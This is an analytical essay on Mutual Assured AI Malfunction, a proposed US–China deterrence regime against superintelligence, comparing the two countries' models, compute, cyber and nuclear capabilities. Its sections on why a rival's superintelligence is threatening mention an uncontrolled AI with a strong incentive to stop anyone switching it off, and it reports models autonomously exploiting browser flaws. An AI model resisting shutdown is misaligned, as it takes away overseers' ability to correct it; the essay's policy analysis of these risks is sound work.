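# Symmetry between the United States and China in AI deterrence, and deterrence by unequal or third parties

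## Deterring superintelligence by threat of sabotage: the two-state case

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed arrangement in which rival states, chiefly the United States and China, keep each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close to it. Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the idea in a policy paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; Alexandr Wang then ran the company Scale AI. They named it after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still strike back.

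The United States and China have not agreed to any such arrangement. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) classifies these as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI work. A deterrence regime would instead rest on each government's belief that the other would sabotage its project.

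### The parts of a deterrent threat

The RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018) distinguishes deterring a state, which means keeping it from doing something it might want to do, from compelling it, which means forcing it to do something it might not want to do. David Abecassis defines the parts of deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI.) The *deterrer* threatens a penalty, the *deterred* is the party whose action the deterrer wants to prevent, and the *red line* is the action that triggers the deterrer's response. For the threat to work, the deterred party has to believe that the deterrer has the means to respond and would do so despite the harm to itself, which Abecassis calls capability and will.

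The essay uses Taiwan as its example. The United States, often with allies, tries to deter China from a large-scale military attack on the island. The United States keeps its intentions vague under a policy of "strategic ambiguity", but the implied red line is the start of such an attack. The threat includes possible military intervention and severe economic consequences, and it works if China judges these worse than anything it could gain by seizing the island. The threat in this example runs in one direction, and China need not be deterring the United States from anything.

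A deterrer can use *denial*, which makes the action likely to fail. The textbook example is arming an ally so that an invasion would stall. It can also use *punishment*, which harms the aggressor even if the action succeeds, as sanctions would harm an invader who won. Most real strategies mix the two. The Taiwan threat, for example, combines troops, who might defeat a landing, with sanctions, which would only punish the invader. Some classic theorists quoted in *What Deters and Why* think denial is more persuasive. A potential aggressor can see defences already in place, but has to guess whether the other side really intends to punish, and carrying out a punishment risks further escalation.

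### Why one state's superintelligence would threaten the others

MAIM starts from the claim that a superintelligence built by one state would endanger every other state, whether or not its builders kept control of it.

If they do keep control, they might hold a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival and keep that position. According to Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons quickly, and its ability to keep fielding breakthroughs faster than anyone else would matter more than any particular weapon. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which presents the original paper, Hendrycks grants that a complete monopoly on power would probably require getting around MAD, which he calls a high bar.

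Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list ways that analysts think an ASI might undermine an adversary's nuclear deterrent. It might find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such schemes. A rival government could still worry without knowing whether Fearon is right. Hendrycks and Khoja give the example of Russia, which would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

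If the builders lost control of the system, it could do harm without being hostile. The main worry, as Rendall and colleagues explain, is that it would pursue goals that damage people as a side effect, for instance by consuming resources they need, and that it would have a strong incentive to stop anyone from switching it off. Such a disaster would spread beyond the country that caused it. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even that country's allies would have grounds for alarm.

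So the argument does not depend on how hard a government thinks superintelligence is to control. A government has reason to fear domination by a rival if it thinks control is easy, and an accident if it thinks control is hard.

*Preventive action* means attacking now because one expects a rival to be stronger later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see reasons to doubt that fear of superintelligence would lead to an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Still, they think a government might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were clearly improving itself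 rapidly.

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reduces the argument to a chain of claims, with the United States in the lead. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, so it will attack American AI projects. The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. If these claims all hold, the United States will not build superintelligence unilaterally. Delaney adds that the logic fits any pair of rivals, so one could swap the two countries or replace China with Russia. Only China deters in this version. The "mutual" in MAIM's name comes from applying the same argument with the roles reversed as well.

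### The red line: an intelligence recursion

The red line named most often in the MAIM papers is an *intelligence recursion*, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from AI that assists human researchers, which is already ordinary practice. In a recursion, each system does the research that produces a better one, which then does the next round faster or better. Because a developer can run many copies of the same system, the supply of trained people no longer limits the research workforce. An initial lead of a few months could grow until no rival could catch up.

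People are also more likely to lose control of AI during a recursion than before it, since they would be giving AI systems broad freedom to design their successors and checking little of the work. That makes the recursion a convenient place for a red line, because rivals who fear domination and those who fear an accident can both object to it.

The line is only useful if there is time to act once someone crosses it. *Breakout time* is the time a state needs to get from permitted AI work to a decisive capability, and the deterrer has to notice, decide and respond within it. In a post that MIRI's essay quotes, Hendrycks describes thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects such a recursion to take months and thinks rivals could detect and disrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise say most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, though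 critics think it could happen much faster.

They also don't think a red line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. On this view, states can begin with an ambiguous line and clarify it through talks. If talks fail, a state can use an early, limited act of sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

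### The escalation ladder

A *maiming attack* is an attack meant to disable a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from quiet and narrow measures to open and broad ones. The ladder starts with espionage to find out what the rival is building, then rises to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, and kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on AI facilities. The top rung is broader hostilities, which put at risk things unrelated to AI.

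Abecassis gives two reasons why a deterrer might want an escalation ladder rather than a single all-or-nothing response. A ladder gives the deterred state a chance to back down before matters get worse, and it lets a deterrer who doesn't know whether milder measures will work try them first. Sabotaging the project itself is deterrence by denial, because it keeps the builder from getting what it was building. If the threat escalates to assets unconnected with AI, it becomes deterrence by punishment.

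In the proposal, the threat also gives states leverage to demand inspections and other forms of transparency from their rivals. In the RAND study's terms, this is compelling rather than deterring, because the rival has to do something and not merely refrain from acting.

Hendrycks and colleagues present the ladder as a description of how states are likely to behave. They do not urge anyone to attack, but they want to make the resulting standoff more stable. Delaney therefore distinguishes MAIM as a forecast (states will block each other's projects this way) from MAIM as a recommendation (this is the safest likely path, so people should help it along), and finds both in the original paper. The recommendations include telling rivals clearly what the rungs are, placing AI infrastructure far from population centres, and letting other states see into data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja add that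 states should avoid hardening their AI projects against sabotage in ways a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The advice that states leave their most valuable AI projects exposed to attack follows from the main difference between MAIM and MAD, which is when the rival acts. Under MAD, the rival retaliates after a first strike has already done its damage. The prospect of retaliation deters the strike, so each side needs an arsenal that would survive one. Under MAIM, the rival disables the AI project before it succeeds. The project therefore has to be vulnerable, because if it could survive any attack, the rival could threaten only broader hostilities.

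Hendrycks and Khoja describe this as the difference between retaliation and preemption. (The original paper uses the term "preventive sabotage"; "preventive" and "preemptive" overlap in this literature.) The closer precedent, in their view, is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They conclude that MAIM does not need retaliation, because a state acts when it sees a rival's project as an imminent threat. They also conclude that it does not need attribution (proof of who carried out an attack), because a government that expects its project to be sabotaged has a reason not to begin, even if it would never learn who did it.

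Because it must act early, a state enforcing MAIM also has to judge from outside how far a rival's research has progressed, and to do so in time to intervene. MAD does not require this judgment, because a nuclear attack is a discrete event.

MAIM is also less ambitious than MAD. MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades, while Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off destabilising ASI projects "for some years", until states can move to a deterrence regime whose stability they can verify better.

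### Seven conditions for success

Abecassis, drawing on earlier work on deterrence by the political scientist Michael Mazarr among others, turns the general theory into a checklist. In slightly reworded form, deterrence succeeds when:

1. The deterred party cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
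4. The deterrer's capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. The deterrer's will to carry it out is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the deterred party could gain, on balance, from the action.
7. The deterred party is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

In the first condition, the unwanted action and the red line are separate things. A state fears a rival that can dominate it, or an AI that nobody controls, but it watches for a recursion. If a rival could reach superintelligence another way, the deterrer might enforce the red line perfectly and still lose. The last condition requires only that costs and consequences have some influence on a government's decisions; the government need not be perfectly rational. As for the sixth condition, the possible gains in MAIM are enormous and hard to estimate, because the outcomes that Hendrycks and colleagues describe range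 from permanent dominance over all opposition to subjugation or destruction.

The checklist describes a threat made by one party to another. A mutual arrangement therefore has to pass it twice, once with the United States as the deterrer and once with China, though Abecassis does not put it this way. The results could differ, because one government might be far better able to see into the other's laboratories, or far more willing to act on what it sees.

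When MIRI's essay applies the checklist to MAIM, it treats the United States and China each as both deterrer and deterred, which is *role symmetry*. Abecassis acknowledges that events might unfold, or at least begin, without that symmetry, and that a third party might do the deterring. The essay leaves both cases out of its analysis, and they are the subject here.

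## What symmetry means, and how far the United States and China have it

Role symmetry concerns who deters whom. *Capability symmetry* concerns means, and two states have it when they are roughly equal in some stated respect. A pair of states can have either kind without the other. A weak state can deter a strong one if it has one reliable way to wreck the strong state's project. Two equally strong states would lack role symmetry if only one of them thought superintelligence worth a confrontation.

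Calling two countries symmetric or asymmetric tells us little unless we say in what respect. Russia and the United States, for example, have nuclear arsenals of similar size, but Russia, as Delaney remarks, cannot compete in AI the way China can.

Six respects bear on whether a threat to sabotage an AI project would work:

- *AI models and computing power* determine how near each state is to the red line and how fast it could move after crossing it.
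- *Ability to sabotage* is what a state can do to its rival's project, mainly by cyberattack.
- *Ability to withstand sabotage* includes rebuilding after an attack as well as stopping one.
- *Knowledge of the rival's projects* determines whether a state would notice a crossing in time.
- *Nuclear and conventional reach* determines which upper rungs of the escalation ladder a state can use.
- *Perceived stakes* are what each government thinks it would lose if the other built superintelligence first.

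Judging symmetry in attack and defence requires comparing American attackers with Chinese defences, and Chinese attackers with American defences. Two states with equally good hackers would still be unequal if only one guarded its data centres well.

### Public models

The best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download the trained model's parameters and run it. The best American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service. The gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore a rough measure of how far China trails the United States.

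The newest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a combined index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. China is ahead among models that anyone can download, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

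The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has come out, and it will drop again when one does. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23. If the release is dated from then, the lag was 52 days.

Most other measures give longer lags:

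- Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap in score was about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests may be the better guide to unfamiliar work.
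- The writer Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

At the other extreme, Willison reports an index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The size of the gap between the two countries therefore depends a good deal on the test, but all of these estimates put it under a year.

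The cause of this steady lag is also disputed. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs, explains the pattern better than independent innovation does. On this account, Chinese developers spend a few months copying each American release and then publish the result. The institute is an advocacy group, and the pattern alone can't settle the matter, since Chinese developers might also trail by a steady few months if they learned from published research or had less computing power. If the institute is right, though, the small lag depends on American companies continuing to release their best models, because rivals couldn't distil a system that a company kept to itself.

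### Unreleased models

A red line applies to the most advanced system inside a laboratory, whether or not the public can use it. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the one between public models.

Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese company releases a model three months after an American company releases an equally capable one. If the American company had used its model internally for four months before release and the Chinese company for one, the real gap was six months. If instead the American company had used its model internally for one month and the Chinese company for four, there was no gap. In general, the real gap is the time between the releases plus the time the American company held its model back, minus the time the Chinese company held back its own.

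Nobody outside the laboratories knows these holding times reliably, but there is some evidence that American companies have models not included in public comparisons. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, mentions a release that OpenAI cancelled. Parrack also counts forced pauses and failed training runs among the setbacks that have delayed the company by weeks to months, so an unreleased model does not always mean that a company's lead is intact.

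An intelligence recursion would make the public lag even less informative. A company whose AI systems were designing their successors would have good reason to use the newest ones for its own research before, or instead of, selling them. The public lag could then stay at three months while the real gap grew.

### Computing power

The gap in computing power, or compute, is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, but China relies more on weaker chips. A Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

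Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute, and Parrack puts the ratio at nine to one. The difference between these estimates matters less than what a state can do with such a large advantage. Parrack argues that compute increasingly substitutes for people, because a country with more of it can run more experiments, AI researchers and other AI workers.

The American advantage in research speed is smaller than the advantage in compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. Running twice as many experiments at once doesn't halve the time a discovery takes. National totals can also mislead because American compute is divided among competing companies. If China pooled its compute in one project and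 the United States did not, the gap between their leading projects would be narrower than the gap between the countries.

Moonshot shows that a company can have a good model and still be short of compute. The company's earlier model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure when the model's weights came out in July 2026. But *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it, because demand had overwhelmed the company's computing capacity.

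Money and American policy both affect how long this will last. Brookings reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Rendall and colleagues note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on chips, for instance by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tightens them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres outside China. Epoch AI counts chips by where they end up, so China's 10% share excludes the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the new rule puts at risk.

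### Ability to sabotage

Governments don't publish what their hackers can do, so the available numbers are for AI models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) identifies GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. It scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar when it had models try to break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's October model with one that Anthropic released in June. The two did about equally well on three new networks, and neither completed the hardest. AISI treats Mythos 5 as representing the closed frontier of June 2026, although it is not Anthropic's most capable model.

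A lag of half a year may not matter much for sabotage, because an attacker needs to be good enough to get past the defences, not better than the rival's attackers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users and worked out how to exploit the flaws those fixes repaired. It compromised six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help. The same approach failed against Chrome, and a guarded training cluster is a much harder target than a browser on an ordinary computer. Still, a model that trails the frontier can evidently do serious damage.

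Comparing the two states is harder than comparing their models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from an American defence consultancy, finds meaningful offensive abilities in both countries' models, but argues that the risk increasingly comes from the whole system, meaning the model together with its tools, the software around it and its freedom to act alone. It adds that suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous attacks against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. If so, China has already used such systems. Any estimate of how well either country's systems would work against the other's AI laboratories is a guess.

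Sabotage can also be physical. Delaney imagines China covertly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or blow up data centres. Delaney doesn't compare the two countries, but this is probably easier to arrange in the United States than in China, where the state watches its population more closely. That would give China an advantage that no benchmark measures.

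### Ability to withstand sabotage

Analysts disagree about how vulnerable AI projects are to attack. Delaney thinks compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that each country has hundreds of AI-related targets, far more than the other could hit without nuclear weapons. Part of the disagreement is about what an attack has to achieve. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it delays AI development by six months, which might only require damaging a few leading sites or corrupting an important training run. Mazarr considers an attack on a country's whole AI industry.

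On the narrower test, both countries look vulnerable, and the United States may be the more tempting target because so much of its compute sits in a few enormous data centres. On the broader test, the United States' advantage in compute helps it defend itself. With seven or nine times as much compute as China, it can lose far more and still have more left. Parrack adds that it could set several AI defenders against every AI attacker that China fields.

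But American laboratories are not yet secure. Parrack, drawing on a 2024 RAND study, writes that they are not on track to secure themselves against attacks by a state and would probably need help to do so. Spreading training across many sites or moving it underground would also help, but Delaney expects this to take so much time and money that China might catch up in the meantime. If China merely claimed to have hidden malicious code in an American training run, the United States might not trust the resulting model with military work. Outsiders know less about Chinese laboratories' defences, so they can't say which country's are better.

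Replacing lost chips would be harder for China than for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks. The two countries share a weak point in Taiwan, where, according to 何, companies package nearly all advanced AI chips.

China's preference for open weights gives it one unusual protection. Once a developer has published a model, copies exist all over the world and no attack can remove them. An attacker could destroy the cluster training Moonshot's next model but could not take away Kimi K3.1 Pro. This protection doesn't extend to models still in development, which are the ones MAIM aims to stop.

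### What each side can see

Open-weight releases make some Chinese work very visible. Americans can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as they like. Chinese developers can only ask the leading American models questions and study the answers, which is enough for distillation but doesn't reveal the weights or training methods.

The United States may not see more overall. A release shows what a company had finished by that date, but not which systems are still in the laboratory or whether AI is already doing the laboratory's research, which a deterrer watching for a recursion would need to know. Both governments depend on espionage to find this out, and China may have the advantage. Delaney credits it with advanced intelligence capabilities and doubts that American projects are secure enough to keep it from following their technical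 progress. Parrack warns that China could take over much or all of the American lead "overnight" by stealing weights or research secrets. How much American intelligence services know about Chinese laboratories is not public.

Hardware is easier to track than research, but estimates are still very uncertain. Epoch AI uses customs records and production data to estimate where chips go. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's compute. An American official relying on such figures could be badly wrong about how much computing power a secret Chinese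 project had. Chinese officials have less trouble estimating American computing power, because American companies announce many of their largest data centres.

Better espionage wouldn't remove every difficulty. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong, so two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who was ahead. Similarly, Delaney says China might follow American research closely and still misjudge what it would lead to. Mazarr doubts that either side's intelligence would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

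### Nuclear and conventional reach

The American nuclear arsenal is several times the size of China's. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 600. China was adding roughly 100 a year, so its total is probably higher now.

The ratio of American to Chinese warheads matters less for MAIM than whether China has enough to set back American AI development. Delaney considers nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronic equipment, including data centres. A few such explosions might set AI development back by years, and the United States probably couldn't intercept every missile. China already has enough warheads for this kind of attack. But the threat is hard to believe, because China would be starting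 a nuclear war with a country that could destroy it.

The two countries differ more in what they could do without nuclear weapons. The United States has bases, ships and bombers within range of China, and China has nothing comparable near the American mainland. China's DF-41 and DF-5B missiles can reach it, but Delaney notes that the United States seemingly could not tell that a strike with them was non-nuclear. American leaders might mistake a conventional attack on a data centre for the start of a nuclear one, and China's leaders, knowing this, would be reluctant to order it. China's escalation ladder therefore has a wide gap between covert sabotage and nuclear use.

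The United States has more options for escalation in that gap, but they may be too limited. Mazarr says neither country could destroy the other's AI industry by conventional means. The United States could, however, openly hit a few selected sites without using a missile that China would mistake for a nuclear one, though this would still be an attack on the territory of a nuclear-armed state.

### What each side believes is at stake

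China would have little reason to risk a war over American superintelligence unless its leaders expected that superintelligence to be decisive, and at present they don't appear to. According to Mazarr, most reports on official thinking in China agree that Chinese experts see no moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual, and they think using AI throughout the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also see lasting advantages in open-weight models, even less powerful ones, because other countries may come to depend on them.

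Rendall and colleagues reach a similar view from China's conduct. China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in the story. There are some signs to the contrary, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

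American statements sound quite different. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" American policy is less consistent than the slogans, as the H200 sales show. American leaders also don't seem to fear imminent defeat. Mazarr says officials and AI executives assume the United States is ahead and can stay there.

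This evidence is limited because public statements are a poor guide to what a few senior leaders believe, and China's government would have reason to hide both alarm and a secret programme. Delaney reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, but thinks Chinese awareness will grow as AI improves. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will come to expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. That is a personal forecast about the coming years and is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think today.

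Taken at face value, the evidence suggests that China has more to fear from a rival's superintelligence because it is behind, yet the United States talks more as if superintelligence would decide everything. If those beliefs lasted, deterrence might work mainly in one direction, with the United States deterring China.

### Which gaps are known, and which are moving

| Respect | United States | China | How well known |
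|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | Best score 368 | Best score 337, 93 days behind | Measured (Raschka) |
| Unreleased models | At least one cancelled release | Unknown | Guessed |
| Compute added since 2022 | 72% of world total | About 10% | Estimated from trade and production data (Epoch AI) |
| Ability to sabotage | Has the leading cyber models | Best open-weight model 6–7 months behind | Models measured (Barry); state hackers guessed |
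| Ability to withstand sabotage | More compute to spare; laboratories not hardened against states | Less compute; 2.7 times as exposed to chip shortages | Supply exposure modelled; the rest guessed |
| Knowledge of rival | Can download and test Chinese models | Can only query the leading American models; probably strong at espionage | Guessed |
| Reach | About 3,700 warheads; conventional forces near China | About 600 warheads; no clearly conventional missile strike on the US mainland | Warheads estimated for January 2025 |
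| Perceived stakes | Leaders speak of a race to win | Experts expect gradual competition | Inferred mainly from public statements |

The compute gap is widening. The American share of newly added compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何. Chinese production is unlikely to reverse this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. During a pause in official Nvidia exports to China, Epoch AI did find that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of the country's AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed.

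The lag in cyber ability, by contrast, has shrunk. AISI estimated it at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026, and its newer tests suggest it has stayed about there. China could therefore become better able to sabotage American projects even as it falls further behind in the compute needed to match them.

Data centres take years to build and China adds warheads gradually, but governments' beliefs could change faster. Mazarr allows that a single, unmistakable threshold on the way to superintelligence might force one or both governments to confront the possibility of strategic defeat. A government that had shown little interest in deterrence could then want it within weeks, and would have to rely on whatever means of sabotage it already had.

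## Does symmetry make deterrence stable?

Suppose both governments came to fear a rival's superintelligence as much as the MAIM papers expect. The case for thinking that the standoff between them would hold runs as follows:

1. Each state can see how far the other's project has got.
2. Each state can disable that project.
3. Each state would lose more if its rival disabled its project than if it held back.
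4. Therefore neither state races.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats the first two, enough visibility into the other side's work and enough ability to sabotage it, as conditions for stability. Without the third, a state might expect sabotage and race anyway.

The standoff could fail if a state races despite the threat, or if a state attacks a rival that was not racing. Guarding against one failure makes the other more likely, because a government that acts on weaker signs of a race will catch more real races but also attack more harmless projects.

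### Seeing the rival's project

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives examples of a missed threat and a false alarm. In the first, American spies miss a powerful new model architecture in China, and China reaches superintelligence unopposed. In the second, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing programme, mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence, and sabotages the programme.

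Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes. First, a foreign government can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are much harder to observe. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, with far less infrastructure than leading American models needed, and it surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. Second, progress may come in bursts, faster than analysts can interpret it. Third, there are many laboratories to watch, including at least a dozen in the United States. Fourth, an agent who can monitor a rival's progress can also steal it, and a state that expects spies has reason to hide its work or spread false information about it.

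Role symmetry makes false alarms more frequent, because two governments are watching instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that each government has a 10% chance per year of mistaking harmless work for a race. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 41% with one watcher and 65% with two whose mistakes are independent.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the development of superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that rival governments would be just as frightened and badly informed without any deterrence regime, and might attack earlier. MAIM would at least add talks, warnings and eventually inspections. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unregulated race would be calmer, but it doesn't establish the first premise, because the inspections don't exist yet.

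Abecassis thinks the plan for getting inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage. But a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't detect, and the inspections are meant to detect crossings. MIRI's essay points out that a state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to AI until its rival let inspectors in. Abecassis thinks such a threat would be unprecedented, that states would resist it as blackmail, and that anything they disclosed under pressure would need careful checking.

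Deterrence can also fail through "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. AI systems take over a laboratory's research gradually, so a recursion may have no obvious start. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and accept the loss of some benefits from advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow that states might need earlier lines with wider safety margins. The two sides disagree less on this point than their essays suggest, but neither explains how to get two governments to accept such a line.

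### Disabling it

Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project down. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they can go back to the last good version and continue if someone corrupts the run. Malicious code can also destroy hardware, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. AI chips vary in design and belong to many operators, who could stop an attack from spreading by switching off the power. It would also be hard to hit enough targets with missiles, and everyone would know who had fired them.

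Hendrycks and Khoja think current projects are much more fragile than this. The hardware costs billions of dollars and sits in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Protecting a project against all of this would take time and money, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked it.

Both accounts could be true, since one concerns whether an attack would end a project and the other how much damage it would do. If two countries are nearly equal, a delay may be enough to change who wins. If the United States is three months ahead and a Chinese attack delays its project by six months, it falls three months behind. But if an American attack also delays China's project by six months, the United States regains its three-month lead and both countries are still racing.

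This resembles what Abecassis has seen in tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in a crisis. In two such exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese players commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides without stopping either. Abecassis had not yet come across a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but calls this "obviously a limited sample". The evidence is also weak because organisers of such games usually decide how much damage an attack does, so the results partly reflect their assumptions.

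*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, reaches a similar conclusion using a formal model. It starts with a one-off game between the United States and China that is a prisoner's dilemma. Both would enjoy the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Adding "wonder weapons", the possibility of preemptive strikes, or repeated play makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. In the basic game, however, the two countries actually sabotage each other, whereas MAIM is supposed to work mainly through the threat of sabotage.

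Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state able to disable a rival's AI project may be deterred by the threat of retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear posture review, for instance, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same threat to show that a vague red line can work. If they are right, it should also discourage China from a serious cyberattack on an American AI project, which weakens another part of their case.

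Wildeford and Delaney add that governments regard training an AI model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage, while MAIM needs them to believe nearly the reverse. Hendrycks and Khoja think attitudes will change as officials grasp what is at stake, as they did towards nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. They also point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals and prepare attacks against them. Both countries would therefore probably have plans ready, but this is weak evidence of whether a president or party leader would approve them.

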